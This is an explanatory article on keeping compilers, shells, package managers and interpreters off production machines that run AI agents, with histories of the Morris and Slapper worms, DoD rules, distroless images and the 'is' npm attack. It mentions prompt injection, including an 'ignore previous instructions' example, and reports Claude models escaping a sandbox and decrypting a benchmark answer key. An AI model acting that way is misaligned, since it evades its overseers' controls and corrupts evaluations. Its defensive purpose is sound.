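# Developer tools on the machines where AI agents run

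## Background: developer tools, permissions and where an agent runs

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Many agents run commands, write short programs and install packages using developer tools, the programs people use to build and change software. Security guides have long told administrators to keep these tools off production machines, which are the servers, virtual machines and containers that serve real users or hold live data. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, with its own operating system. A container, which is lighter, runs a program with its own set of files but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with other containers on the same machine. Administrators cannot keep developer tools off a production machine if an agent working there needs a compiler or a package manager.

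### The agent runtime

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes an agent as a model in a self-directed loop, planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. On each turn, the software around the model sends it the text of the task so far and a list of available actions. The model returns the name of an action and its inputs, such as a file to open. The software carries out the action and adds the result to the text for the next turn. The model usually runs on its provider's servers and does not access files directly. All effects on files, databases and networks come from the agent runtime, which consists of the process, files, accounts and network access that the software uses to carry out the agent's actions.

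Anthropic divides an agent into four parts: the model, the instructions and guardrails around it, the tools it can use, and the environment where it runs. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) divides it into model, tools, environment and authority. Listing authority separately is useful here because the same tool in the same environment can be harmless under one account and very damaging under another.

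### What the tools do

A shell is a program that starts other programs from typed commands. When a user types a program's name, the shell finds the program on the disk, runs it under the user's account and shows what it prints. A shell can also feed the output of one program into the next, so one line can search a thousand files, compress the matches and send them across a network. A single "run a shell command" action therefore lets a model use every program on the machine that its account may run.

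A compiler translates source code into a program that the processor can execute. An interpreter, such as Python or Node.js, runs source code directly. A compiler can be removed from a server once the programs there are built, because they no longer need it. But a service written in Python needs the Python interpreter for as long as it runs, and that interpreter can run any other Python code too.

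A package manager downloads and installs software, along with the other packages it depends on. Many packages include scripts that run during installation with the permissions of whoever started the installation, so installing a package often means running a stranger's code. Some companies keep a package mirror, an internal server that stores copies of public packages, so their machines can install software without connecting to the internet. Debuggers, which inspect and alter running programs, are also developer tools.

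Programmers write and try out code on development machines, often their own laptops. A build machine compiles the source code, tests it and packages the result. Production machines run the packaged software and, in a conventional company, don't need the tools that made it. The US standards agency NIST supports this separation in Special Publication 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. The controls include testing changes in an environment separate from the operational one and limiting who may alter components in production.

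Keeping an agent on the build side of that line does not make it safe, because build machines often hold the credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) that are used to publish or deploy software. Goel describes an agent that runs in a restricted container but can trigger a build pipeline. The pipeline runs elsewhere with production credentials and the right to deploy, so the agent can use it to do things that its own container does not allow.

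### Programs, actions and permissions

People who say that an agent "has no shell" may mean that the machine has no shell installed, or that the model has no action that starts one. If a shell is installed but none of the agent's actions can start it, the model has no ordinary way to use it, but an intruder who breaks into the same service through a software flaw may well use it. Permissions are a separate matter. An agent with a shell action might run under an account that can read only one folder, or under an administrator's account that can read everything.

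OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* (2025), an entry in the non-profit foundation's list of security risks, distinguishes excessive functionality from excessive permissions. It also covers excessive autonomy, where an agent takes high-impact actions without anyone's approval. In one of its examples, an agent has to write output to a file. If a developer gives the model a shell action for this, the model can also run any other command. OWASP recommends an action that only writes files. This change does not affect the installed programs or the account.

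Goel tested how often an agent uses a broad action when a narrower one would do. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and had five actions: reading a file, writing a file, running a shell command, making a web request and running a pipeline. On a task that needed only file access, it used the shell in four runs out of ten. Removing the shell prevented this, and the agent then finished the task in six runs instead of seven. With one model and ten runs, that drop could easily be chance. The test shows that the behaviour occurs, but gives little evidence of how common it is in newer models or real deployments.

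### Least privilege and least functionality

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for shared computers. One of them, the principle of least privilege, says that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. They also argued that it reduces interactions among privileged programs, leaving fewer programs to audit when a privilege is misused. NIST's version, control AC-6, explicitly covers processes that act on behalf of users, a description that fits AI agents.

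Least functionality is the rule that a system should contain only the software and services its task requires. Under control CM-7 in NIST's catalogue, an organisation configures each system to provide only "mission essential capabilities", and prohibits or restricts the functions, ports, protocols, software and services it has listed. NIST advises organisations to consider removing unused software and, where feasible, to give each component a single function. In a stricter variant, the organisation lists the programs that may run, and the system blocks all others.

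Least privilege limits permissions, while least functionality limits what is available to run. A system can satisfy one and violate the other. A server with an unused compiler violates least functionality, even if every account has only the permissions its work requires. A container that holds only one small program satisfies least functionality, but it violates least privilege if that program logs in to the company database as an administrator and only ever reads one table. A flaw in the program would then expose the whole database.

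CM-7 also leaves room for developer tools. NIST lets each organisation define what counts as essential, and a team whose agent repairs code can reasonably include a compiler. One of the control's optional additions allows user-installed software if it runs in a confined environment with limited privileges. Saltzer and Schroeder likewise wrote that their principles "serve best as warnings". They saw a violation as a symptom of possible trouble, and said designers should check that they have dealt with the trouble or that it is unimportant.

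The permissions that matter most for agents are often ones that nobody chose to grant. Ambient authority means permissions and credentials that any code in an environment can use without asking for them. A typical example is a password in an environment variable, a named setting that the operating system passes to each program it starts. In another of Goel's scenarios, where such variables held secrets, the agent leaked them in all ten runs. After Goel removed the secrets from the environment, the agent leaked none and still completed its task every time. This test also used only ten runs and one model, but the explanation does not depend on the sample size, because code cannot leak a password that is not there.

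Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains that the developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can declare its permissions in advance, whereas an agent's task exists only once a user has typed it. The paper gives the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service where programmers store code and track problems. The right permissions are to open that issue and write in its comment box, with no access to anything else in the user's account. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the right permissions change, and by then the agent has read text from outsiders that might influence any new choice of permissions. General coding agents face this problem, which agents with one narrow, fixed job mostly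 avoid.

NIST has begun to adapt its controls to agents. Its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists planned guidance for single agents and for groups of agents. The name follows a September 2026 executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. As of 20 October 2026, the page offered a concept paper and an outline on predictive systems but no finished guidance for agents, so each organisation still has to work out what CM-7 means on a machine where an agent writes code.

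### How agents go wrong

The simplest kind of failure is a mistake, which doesn't require an attacker. The model misreads a request or a situation, and the software carries out the wrong action. For example, an agent told to delete old test records might delete live ones with similar names.

In prompt injection, text in the material an agent reads makes it follow an outsider's instructions. Anthropic gives the example of an email that tells an agent to ignore its previous instructions and forward the user's last ten messages to a stranger. Such text is difficult to filter out because agents also legitimately take instructions from what they read. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a tool's documentation is supposed to change an agent's behaviour. When Goel added a content filter, the share of runs in which the agent followed injected instructions fell only from nine in ten to five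 in ten. Practitioners put prompt injection first in OWASP's August 2026 list of risks, for the third year in a row. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) notes that there are relatively few recorded cases.

An agent can also reach its goal through means nobody intended. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox (a restricted environment for running code) to complete a task, and have searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. One model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key. Nobody had attacked these models, and they had understood their tasks well enough. Anthropic's engineers observe that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions, including ways nobody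 thought to forbid. Better models may therefore reduce failures caused by mistakes but leave this kind of failure unchanged or make it worse.

### A billing agent, with tools added one at a time

Suppose a company's website has an agent that answers customers' questions about their bills. The service is written in Python and runs in a container. The agent's only action is to look up invoices. The software takes the customer's number from the login session, runs a fixed query and returns the result, so the model does not write the query. The service's database account can read the invoices table and nothing else, and a firewall lets the container open connections only to the database and the model's provider.

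The table adds a shell, a package manager and open egress in turn. Egress is network traffic that leaves a machine or sandbox.

| Set-up | What the agent can reach | What still limits it |
|---|---|---|
| One database query | The invoices of the customer who is logged in | The fixed query, the database account, the firewall |
| Shell added | Every program and file open to the service's account, including Python and the database password; with those, all customers' invoices | The database account, the firewall |
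| Package manager added, with a route to the company's mirror | Any package on the mirror, such as a network scanner, and any code that runs when it installs | The database account, the firewall (now with one more opening) |
| Open egress added | Any address on the internet, to send data out or bring programs in | The database account |

With the single query, the agent cannot show one customer another's bills, but it can still quote the wrong amount or repeat false information that an outsider put in an invoice. OWASP describes a similar arrangement for an agent that recommends products, and advises enforcing the limit through the database's own permissions so that it doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

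The shell makes the largest difference. The database account could always read the whole table, and only the fixed query confined the agent to one customer. With a shell, the agent can find the password and read the whole table with a few lines of Python. If a careless administrator had also given the account permission to change records, the agent could now use that permission, which the fixed query would have prevented. The firewall helps less than it appears to, because an attacker can log in as a customer, type the malicious instructions into the chat and read other people's invoices in the reply.

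For an agent that can already write and run Python, a package manager mostly saves work, by supplying tools that other people have written and tested. It also creates a new danger, because those people's code runs with access to the database password. Removing the operating system's package manager may not prevent this, because Python has its own, which can usually install packages without administrator rights in a folder that the service's account owns.

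Once egress is open, stolen invoices can go to any address, and an outsider can control the shell remotely through a connection that the agent opened. Removing the package manager at this stage would achieve little, because Python can download files without it. The database account is the only entry that stays in the last column throughout. It cannot keep the invoices secret, but it prevents the agent from altering them or reading other tables.

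There are three competing approaches to an agent that seems to need such tools. The first is to remove the tools anyway, for instance by running the service from a distroless image, a container image that holds an application and its libraries but no shell or package manager. The second is to keep the tools and isolate the machine. This can be done with a sandbox, which limits the files, network addresses and system functions that the code inside can reach, or with a microVM, a small virtual machine that has its own kernel and starts quickly enough to serve a single task. The third is to restrict the agent's authority by limiting its credentials and network routes so that even someone with full control of its shell could do little harm.

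## The Morris worm and the rule against compilers on servers

The Morris worm is the best-known attack that depended on its victims' compilers. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. Robert T. Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the worm on the evening of 2 November 1988, and it spread to computers running Berkeley's version of the Unix operating system and related versions. It destroyed no data, but it infected the same machines repeatedly until many were too overloaded to do other work. Arce and Levy, in *Attack Trends* (2003), estimate that it infected under 5 per cent of the 60,000 computers then on the Internet.

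### How the worm used the compiler

Spafford (1988), in *The Internet Worm Program*, worked out the sequence from decompiled copies. The worm had several ways in. One was a debugging option in the mail program sendmail, which let a stranger put a command where the recipient's address should be. Another was an over-long message to finger, a service that gave out information about users. The excess text overwrote part of the service's memory and made it start a shell. The worm also guessed passwords, and it used machines that accepted logins from one another without a password. Whichever way it got in, it could then run shell commands on the victim, and it continued like this:

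1. The attacking machine sent the source code of a small C program as text, and the victim's shell saved it in a temporary folder.
2. The shell ran the victim's own C compiler on the file and started the resulting program.
3. The small program connected back to the attacking machine and fetched three files: the main body of the worm for Sun 3 computers, the main body for VAX computers, and its own source code for use on the next victim.
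4. The small program then became a shell under the attacking machine's control. Through it, the attacking machine had the victim link one of the main bodies (join it to the system's libraries to make a complete program) and start it. If that failed, it tried the other.

The worm therefore used the compiler command twice, once to compile the small program and once to link the large one. The small program was 99 lines long, according to an analysis by Donn Seeley summarised in *The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (Reynolds, 1989).

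Morris seems to have turned to the compiler because a simpler plan failed. Eichin and Rochlis (1989) report in *With Microscope and Tweezers* that Gene Myers, who studied Cornell's mail logs, believed the author had first tried to email finished programs. That could not work because the mail protocol carried only seven-bit text, and a compiled program uses all eight bits of each byte. Source code could get through because it is text, and the same 99 lines would compile on both a Sun and a VAX, which had different processors.

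On a machine with no compiler, the worm's source code would have arrived, but the command to compile it would have failed, and the attacking machine would have waited for a connection that never came. This would have stopped the worm only because it had no other way to proceed. The attacker's commands would still have run on the machine, and different commands could have read or deleted any file the hijacked account had access to.

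### Renaming the compiler as an emergency defence

Programmers at Berkeley had interim advice ready by 5 a.m. the next day. They told administrators to patch sendmail and to rename the compiler, the linker or both so that the worm could not find them. At that hour, nobody fighting the worm knew that it also came in through the finger service. Ed Wang of Berkeley worked this out at about 8 a.m., but nobody read the email reporting it until the crisis had passed. That evening, people at MIT saw the worm attacking from a machine they had believed immune because its copy of sendmail had the debugging option turned off.

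Renaming the compiler worked against every route the worm used, including the one that nobody had yet found. Taking away a tool that an attack needs can stop it even when it comes through an unknown hole, which a patch can't do because someone has to find the hole first. Eichin and Rochlis called the measure "drastic" but "effective". They also judged it much less inconvenient than disconnecting from the network, since users could still run the compiler under its new name.

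Renaming the compiler was a narrow defence, because a worm that searched the disk for it would have found it. Administrators could also stop the infection by creating a folder called "sh" in the temporary directory, because the worm tried to save its main program there under that name. Both tricks worked because the worm followed a fixed sequence of steps.

Other people isolated their machines or proposed tighter permissions. Disconnecting a site from the network reliably stopped the worm but also cut the site off from the repair instructions. When operators of the big mail relays shut them down, some critical messages arrived as much as 20 hours late. The worm could test its password guesses quietly because any user could read the file of encrypted passwords. Eichin and Rochlis called this a violation of least privilege. Spafford recommended a password file that only administrators could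 read, and a separate account for each network service. Those changes would have slowed the worm's spread through user accounts, but not through sendmail or finger.

### Slapper, 2002

In September 2002 another worm, Slapper, compiled itself on the machines it infected. It attacked Apache web servers running Linux on Intel processors, through a flaw in OpenSSL, the software that encrypted their connections. According to an advisory from CERT/CC (2002), a US centre that coordinated responses to security incidents, the worm placed an encoded copy of its source code in the victim's temporary folder, decoded it, compiled it with the GNU compiler gcc and ran the result. It infected thousands of machines and joined them into a network that could flood other sites with traffic.

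The compiler was less essential to Slapper than to the Morris worm. Arce and Levy count at least six Linux distributions and nine minor versions of Apache among the targets, and compiling on each machine let the worm use whatever libraries were there. Slapper as written would have failed without gcc. But the targets all had the same family of processor, so a slightly different version, sent as a ready-built program with its own libraries, would probably have run on most of them.

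CERT/CC told administrators to install the corrected OpenSSL and then recompile every application that used it, which requires a compiler on some machine. It did not recommend removing compilers. The Linux company Red Hat had offered its customers ready-built corrected versions since 29 July, more than six weeks before the worm appeared. CERT/CC also advised administrators to filter network traffic, noting that public servers rarely need to open connections to the Internet. Filtering could stop an infected machine from receiving commands or attacking others, but CERT/CC warned that it gave "no protection whatsoever against the initial infection". The Morris worm would have been easier to block by filtering, because its small program had to connect outwards to fetch the rest.

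### The written rule

The US Defense Department made the lesson a formal requirement in its Security Technical Implementation Guides, which list settings that its administrators must apply and inspectors can check. *Installation of compilers on production web server is prohibited* (2010), the STIG Viewer page for rule V-2236 in the October 2010 web server guide, classes a compiler as a medium-severity "finding", or fault to correct. The stated reason is that a compiler "facilitates the malicious user's task" of building altered programs and planting malware. The guide gives the example of an attacker who uploads source code and compiles it on the server under attack, as both worms did.

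Under this rule, inspectors search every hard drive for compilers, and their list of file names includes Python.exe. Python is normally classed as an interpreter, but listing it makes sense because an attacker who can run source code directly has less need to compile it. The guide exempts Microsoft's .NET Framework, Oracle's Java compiler, the web platform ColdFusion (unless the site uses it for development) and the Java tools that accompany certain web applications. These exemptions follow from what the services need, since a server that builds its pages from Java templates, for example, has to compile those templates. Administrators may keep any other compiler that a system requires, but only they may run it.

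The Defense Department's version for Apache 2.2 on Unix, *Installation of a compiler on production web server is prohibited* (2019), on the same website, replaces the named products with a general exception. A compiler may stay if administrators need it to install, patch or upgrade an application suite, or if the suite would break without it. They must then document it with the responsible security officer and restrict it to administrators. The later rule for Oracle's HTTP Server gives the same reason almost word for word but states no exceptions. Its only remedy, listed in ATO Pathways' *A production OHS Installation must prohibit the installation of a compiler*, is to ask the system administrator to remove any compilers. Tenable's page of the same title, for users of its Nessus scanner, shows the rule still in version 2, release 3 of the Oracle guide.

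Restricting the compiler to administrators would have worked about as well against either worm as removing the compiler. Slapper ran under the web server's own account, and the Morris worm, as Eichin and Rochlis note, almost never broke in as an administrator. This restriction helps much less once an intruder gains administrator rights, but by then the intruder could install a compiler even if it had been removed.

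Civilian guidance is more general. *Guide to General Server Security* (NIST SP 800-123; Scarfone, Jansen and Tracy, 2008) tells federal agencies to remove or disable unnecessary services, applications and network protocols. If an installer adds unneeded programs, administrators should remove them immediately afterwards. Such programs are present, according to the guide, because manufacturers usually choose default settings for features and ease of use at the expense of security. An unused compiler falls under this advice, as it does under NIST's least-functionality control. A checklist from the University of Texas at Austin is more specific but less strict, telling administrators to remove compilers from production systems "if possible".

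Lynis, a free program that audits Unix-like systems, now automates the same idea with a check, HRDN-7220, that looks for installed compilers. CISOfy's *Limit access to compilers*, the page that documents the check, gives privilege escalation as an example of the danger, in which an intruder with an ordinary account compiles a program that exploits a flaw in the operating system and becomes an administrator. In the case of Slapper, CERT/CC warned that an attacker might use a second flaw in this way. CISOfy accepts that some systems need a compiler because they install updates as source code.

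The monitoring company Datadog bases its rule *Containers should not execute compilers* on how teams build containers. With immutable infrastructure, a team compiles everything while building the container image and replaces running containers instead of changing them, so there is no legitimate reason to run a compiler in production. Datadog first tells the administrator to find out which compiler ran and in which container, look for freshly compiled files, and check whether the compiler came with the image or arrived after the container started. A compiler that came with the image may only be left over from the build, but if it arrived later, somebody or something installed it.

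### Intruders who bring their own programs

Neither the Defense Department's text nor the Lynis and Datadog pages give figures for intrusions the rule has stopped, and some administrators doubt that it stops many. The Practical Linux Hardening Guide's *Compilers* lists commands for disabling compilers but also objects that an attacker who can get into a server "can get own tools in as well". The history of the two worms largely supports the objection. Berkeley's Unix already included uuencode, a program that converts any file to plain text for mailing, so a more careful author could probably have sent finished programs in 1988.

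Boelen, in *Why remove compilers from your system?*, answers that bringing tools takes an attacker extra time and effort. Some malicious code, such as a Linux kernel module, has to match the victim's system exactly, and the easiest way to get a match is to build it there. Boelen adds that an attacker may only be able to write to folders from which the system will not run programs. That barrier is useful, but it has little to do with removing the compiler, since it would also stop a program that the attacker compiled on the machine. Removing the compiler adds one layer of defense among several, and Boelen says that this alone will not make a system "a magnitude more secure".

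Removing a compiler also saves a little maintenance, because administrators do not have to update it and their backups are slightly smaller. Removal causes little inconvenience on a server that never builds software. The Practical Linux Hardening Guide adds that each extra program may contain bugs for an attacker to exploit. This matters less for a compiler than for a network service. A compiler normally runs with the permissions of whoever starts it, so a bug in it rarely gives anything new to an intruder who can already run commands.

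The more important benefit may be that intrusions are easier to notice. On a server where nobody compiles, any compiler activity deserves attention. On the night of the Morris worm, staff at the MIT Media Lab noticed strange shell and compiler processes, killed them, took them for "a local runaway program" and went out to dinner. People at a research lab compiled programs all the time, so the processes didn't look like an attack. They would have been much more suspicious on a dedicated mail server. This benefit comes from nobody using a compiler on the machine, so an administrator could watch for compiler activity without removing anything. Removing the compiler still makes an intrusion easier to recognize, because an intruder then has to install one before running it.

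### Attackers who use what they find

Attackers have continued to compile on their victims' machines, often for a different reason from Morris's. MITRE ATT&CK's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, explains that source code can evade security products designed to inspect compiled programs. Its examples include the groups Rocke and Sea Turtle, which used gcc on victims' machines. On Windows, MuddyWater used csc.exe, a compiler that comes with the .NET Framework, which the Defense Department's 2010 rule exempted. Gamaredon compiled a downloader on infected machines with a library included in .NET. Other attackers bring a compiler with the source code.

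MITRE concludes that this method "cannot be easily mitigated with preventive controls" because it abuses features of the system. That is fair for .NET, but too pessimistic for a Linux web server, where gcc is usually optional and an administrator can uninstall it. MITRE advises monitoring compiler use and comparing it with other suspicious behaviour, so that ordinary programming does not set off false alarms.

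Compilers are only a small share of the tools already on a victim's systems that attackers can use. Security specialists call such attacks "living off the land" (LOTL). The US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from five countries warn in *Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL* (2024) that state-sponsored attackers from China and Russia have used such tools to stay inside critical infrastructure. Attackers who use them don't have to write their own, and their activity looks like an administrator's normal work. CISA's testers, who attack organisations with permission, report that an intruder could take over a whole Windows network with little or no investment in tools.

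On Linux, CISA names curl (which transfers files), the service manager systemd and Python among the programs that attackers commonly use. Some less obvious ones can also run commands, including the text editor vim and the archiving program tar. An administrator who removed everything an intruder might misuse would have a server that nobody could maintain. CISA therefore recommends several measures together:

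- Uninstall software that a particular machine does not require.
- Choose a small set of administrative tools, log their use in detail, and block or raise an alert on all others.
- Establish what normal use looks like, including which accounts run which tools and when.
- Watch servers exposed to the Internet especially closely, because intruders often depend on installed tools in the first stage of an attack there.

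For tools that administrators need, CISA says defenders "should not block or limit their use indiscriminately". The guidance so far as it goes supports removing an unneeded compiler, but it relies much more on logging, restricted accounts and separated networks to catch an intruder who uses the tools that remain.

### When the intruder can write code for whatever it finds

The Morris worm carried its main program for two types of computer and had one way to install it. An attacker's AI agent on a server has more options. If a command fails because there is no compiler, the model receives the error message on its next turn and can propose rewriting the program in Python or Perl, using a series of shell commands, or downloading a ready-built copy. The delay that Boelen hopes to impose on a human attacker could shrink to a few turns. Renaming the compiler would achieve even less, because an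 agent with a shell can list the programs on the disk and try them.

Removing the compiler helps more on a machine that also lacks an interpreter and has few network routes. If an interpreter is present, an intruder can do most of what they want on a server without compiled code, such as searching files for passwords, querying a database or sending data out. Boelen's barrier of folders from which programs cannot run doesn't fully prevent this, because the system will often still let Python read and run a script from such a folder. A kernel module does have to be compiled, so without a compiler the agent would have to build it elsewhere and bring it in, which is harder when there are few network routes.

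The 2010 rule cites the threat of a malicious user and, where a compiler is necessary, allows only administrators to run it. It did not have to account for a company's own agent. If the agent's job is to build or repair software, the company must either deny it the compiler or give it an administrator's permissions, which are far more dangerous than the compiler. A separate group of accounts that may run the compiler suits an agent better, and The Practical Linux Hardening Guide gives the commands for setting one up. The group controls who can compile, but not what the compiled program does with the agent's credentials.

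The agent also makes compiler use a weaker sign of an intrusion. If it compiles code many times a day, a defender learns almost nothing from one more run of gcc, much as at the Media Lab in 1988. CISA already complains that automated systems with high privileges produce too many suspicious-looking records for analysts. It recommends defining in advance when such a system runs, which machines it contacts and which accounts it affects. That is practical for a nightly backup, but a general-purpose agent may do something different on every task. A company can still limit the agent to one account and a set list of machines, even if it cannot predict which commands the agent will run.

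On a server whose agent never needs to compile, removing gcc still takes little effort and keeps the alarm useful. But many agents are written in Python, so the interpreter has to stay, even in a distroless image, and the agent or an intruder may find a way to use it.

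## Container images without a shell or package manager

A distroless image leaves out almost every program the application doesn't need, including compilers, the shell, the package manager and everyday commands such as the one that lists files. A container image is a stack of read-only layers of files, and developers usually add their application on top of a ready-made base image, so most containers inherit many of these tools. In 2022 the official image for Debian Linux held 96 packages, according to Trend Micro's *Enhancing Cloud Security by Reducing Container Images Through Distroless Techniques*. *Closing the Gap* (2026) cites a finding that 93.7 per cent of influential images on Docker Hub, the largest public collection, inherit known vulnerabilities from their base.

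### How a distroless image is made

Google publishes the best-known distroless images, and iximiuz Labs' *What's Inside Distroless Container Images* describes their layers. The smallest, called "static", is about 2 MB. It holds a standard set of folders, a list of user accounts, time zone data, and the certificates a program needs to check that it has reached the right website. The "base" image adds the C library and an encryption library, bringing the total to about 21 MB, and "cc" adds a few more libraries that many compiled programs need. The Python and Node.js images add the language's interpreter to "cc". All these files come from Debian, so the name "distroless" (without a Linux distribution) is not quite accurate.

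Developers cannot install anything in such an image in the usual way, because the installation commands need a shell. They use a two-stage build instead. Suppose the company with the billing agent rewrites it in Node.js:

1. The first stage starts from the standard Node.js image, a full Debian system with developer tools. The build copies in the agent's code and runs npm, Node's package manager. npm downloads the packages that the agent uses when it runs and skips those that only its programmers need.
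2. The second stage starts from the distroless Node.js image, in a variant that runs programs as an ordinary user instead of as the administrator. The build copies the application's folder from the first stage and sets the command that starts the agent.
3. The company deploys only the second image. The first stage never leaves the build machine.

| Component | Build stage | Production image |
|---|---|---|
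| The agent's code and the npm packages it uses | Yes | Yes |
| Node.js | Yes | Yes |
| C library, encryption library, certificates | Yes | Yes |
| Shell and commands such as ls and cat | Yes | No |
| Package managers (npm and Debian's apt) | Yes | No |
| Download programs (curl and wget) | Yes | No |
| C compiler and git | Yes | No |

The build copies the application's whole folder, so a file of passwords that a programmer left there goes into production too. Google offers "debug" variants that include a shell, and Chainguard's *Getting started with distroless container images* describes that company's "-dev" images, which have a shell or package manager for use in the build stage. A developer who names one of these in the second stage by mistake puts those tools back into the production image. The project's instructions, reproduced on the software index ecosyste.ms, require the start command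 to be written as a list of separate words, because otherwise the container software tries to pass it to a shell that is not there.

### What each missing tool prevents

Many attacks on web applications hide a command inside text that the application passes to a shell. A distroless image has no shell, so that step fails, and so does any malware written as a shell script. The agent's own shell action would also fail, so this kind of image suits the billing agent but not an agent that works by running commands.

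Without apt, an intruder with administrator rights cannot install a network scanner or a compiler with a single command. Without curl or wget, the intruder also loses the usual way to download the next piece of an attack. Even harmless utilities can help attackers. Trend Micro, a security company, reports that attackers often send their programs in encoded form and rely on the victim's copy of base64, a small decoding tool present in all the ordinary base images the company examined. Starting from an almost empty image avoids having to delete such tools one at a time. Trend Micro considered that approach but thought that listing them all would take too much effort and that attackers would find uses for whatever remained.

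The interpreter is the exception. Docker's *Minimal or distroless images* lists Python and Java among the things that a minimal image keeps, because the application cannot run without them. Node.js can do most of the work of the missing tools:

- It can read, write and list files, which replaces the basic shell commands.
- It has a built-in function for downloading from the web, which replaces curl.
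- An npm package is mostly a folder of JavaScript files, so a short script can download one, unpack it and load it without npm.
- It can save a ready-built program to disk, mark it as executable and start it. One such program, BusyBox, contains a shell and a download tool in a single file.

An intruder can give Node.js new code without a shell. An example in DZone's *fearless distroless* starts a distroless Node.js container with a line of JavaScript on the command line, and Node.js runs it. An interpreter is therefore a developer tool. The Defense Department recognised this when it listed Python.exe among the compilers.

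Attackers still need a way to use the interpreter. The billing agent's model can only look up invoices, so a customer who takes control of the model through prompt injection cannot run JavaScript. Attackers could use Node.js through a code execution flaw or a malicious package that the agent loads. If the developers give the model an action that runs code, anyone who can influence the model can also use the interpreter, and the missing shell makes little difference.

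A team can avoid the problem by writing the agent in a compiled language such as Go or Rust. The agent can then run on the "static" image, which has no interpreter. Intruders would have to bring their own program and find a way to start it, or exploit a flaw in how the agent handles memory. For an agent with a few fixed actions, this is the most thorough way to remove the tools.

### The "is" package, July 2025

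On 19 July 2025, attackers published malicious versions of "is", a small npm package that checks what type a value is. Developers downloaded it about 2.8 million times a week. According to StepSecurity, a company that protects build systems, the attackers took over the npm account of one of the package's older maintainers, probably with a phishing email. The account had lost access to the package, so the attackers wrote to the current maintainers and blamed npm for the removal. Jordan Harband, one of those maintainers, found the story plausible and restored the access. The malicious versions appeared the next morning, and no one noticed for six hours.

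The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which oversees Kubernetes and other container software, cited the case in an article arguing for distroless images. According to the article, ordinary containers gave the malware tools to download more programs, connect to remote servers and stay on the system. The foundation argued that a distroless container would have "neutered" the impact because the malware would have had "no shell to execute or tools to abuse".

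Boychenko and Gooding (2025) analysed the code for the security company Socket in *npm ‘is’ Package Hijacked in Expanding Supply Chain Attack*. When an application loaded the package, the malware rebuilt a hidden script in memory and ran it. The script collected details of the machine and all its environment variables, opened a connection to the attackers and sent them the data. It then ran every message it received as JavaScript. Boychenko and Gooding call this a "remote shell", but it did not use the system's shell. Snyk's *Embedded Malicious Code Affecting is package* (2025) describes the same sequence.

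| What the malware did | What it needed | Available in a distroless Node.js image? | What could have blocked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran its hidden script | Node.js | Yes | Keeping the bad version out of the build |
| Read the environment variables | Node.js | Yes | Keeping secrets out of the variables |
| Sent data to the attackers | An npm package called ws and an outgoing connection | If the application includes ws | A firewall |
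| Ran the attackers' code | Node.js and the same connection | Yes | A firewall |
| Overwrote its own file in order to persist | Permission to write to that file | Not if another account owns the file | File permissions |

CNCF's claim is therefore wrong about this malware, which needed neither a shell nor any of the other tools that a distroless image removes. The malware would have failed in an application without the ws package, but that doesn't depend on the base image. The claim is partly true of what the attackers might have done next. If they had sent JavaScript that started shell commands, those commands would have failed, and the attackers would have had to rewrite them for Node.js. CNCF also reports up to 70 per cent fewer security incidents among organisations that use distroless images, but cites no source.

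For the billing agent, restricting network access and keeping the database password out of environment variables matter more than removing the shell and package manager. In the two-stage build, npm would have downloaded the malicious version in the first stage, and the build would have copied it into production with the other packages. If the agent kept its database password in an environment variable, the malware would have read it. The agent's firewall would have blocked the malware's connection, but if the container had been able to connect to any address, the attackers could have taken the password and then sent JavaScript to copy the whole invoices table.

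The ordinary-user variant of the image would have helped limit persistence. The build runs as the administrator, so the administrator owns the application's files and an agent running as an ordinary user cannot overwrite them. But the malicious package was part of the image, so it would have started again with every new container until the team rebuilt the image without it.

Node.js has an option that would have stopped this script by preventing programs from turning text into code the way the malware did. The option does not cover the built-in vm module, which can do the same thing, so a slightly different script would have worked.

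### How much software goes, and how often programs break

Researchers call removing unused software "debloating". Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable*, ran typical tasks in 15 machine-learning containers, recorded which files each task opened and deleted the rest. This shrank the containers by 36 to 80 per cent and cut their known vulnerabilities by 66 to 99 per cent. None of the tasks used any of the 203 packages installed with Conda, a package manager popular with data scientists. The researchers compared performance before and after debloating in three of the containers and found no loss of accuracy.

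The vulnerability counts make the security gain look larger than it is. In one container, 462 of the 887 known vulnerabilities belonged to linux-libc-dev, a package needed only for compiling. Scanners list Linux kernel flaws under this package because its files come from the kernel's source code. Deleting the package does not fix the kernel, which the container shares with its host. In another container, the total fell from 1,612 to 425, but 12 of the 13 critical vulnerabilities remained.

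Brown, Meily and colleagues (2023) chose not to count removed vulnerabilities in *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools*. They argue that a patch is usually a cheaper and safer fix for a known flaw, and that a flaw in unused code may be harmless if attackers cannot trigger it. Debloating can also remove undiscovered flaws, but only those in unused code, and nobody can count them. Vendors' claims deserve the same caution. In *Most Container Risk Comes From Software That Never Runs*, RapidFort, which sells a debloating product, advertises "up to 99.9%" fewer exploitable vulnerabilities.

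Tools that automatically remove unused files from containers often break them. Zhang, Leitner and colleagues (2023), in *The Cure is in the Cause*, tried two existing tools on the 20 most downloaded application containers on Docker Hub. One tool produced a working container in 7 cases and the other in 8. Both tools watch which files a running container opens, so they miss files that it reads only while starting, and they also miss some later uses. One of them, SlimToolkit, kept test records that the researchers had put in a database, so publishing an image it produced could expose private data. The researchers' own tool works inside the container's file system and handled all 20. More than half of those containers were over 60 per cent unused files.

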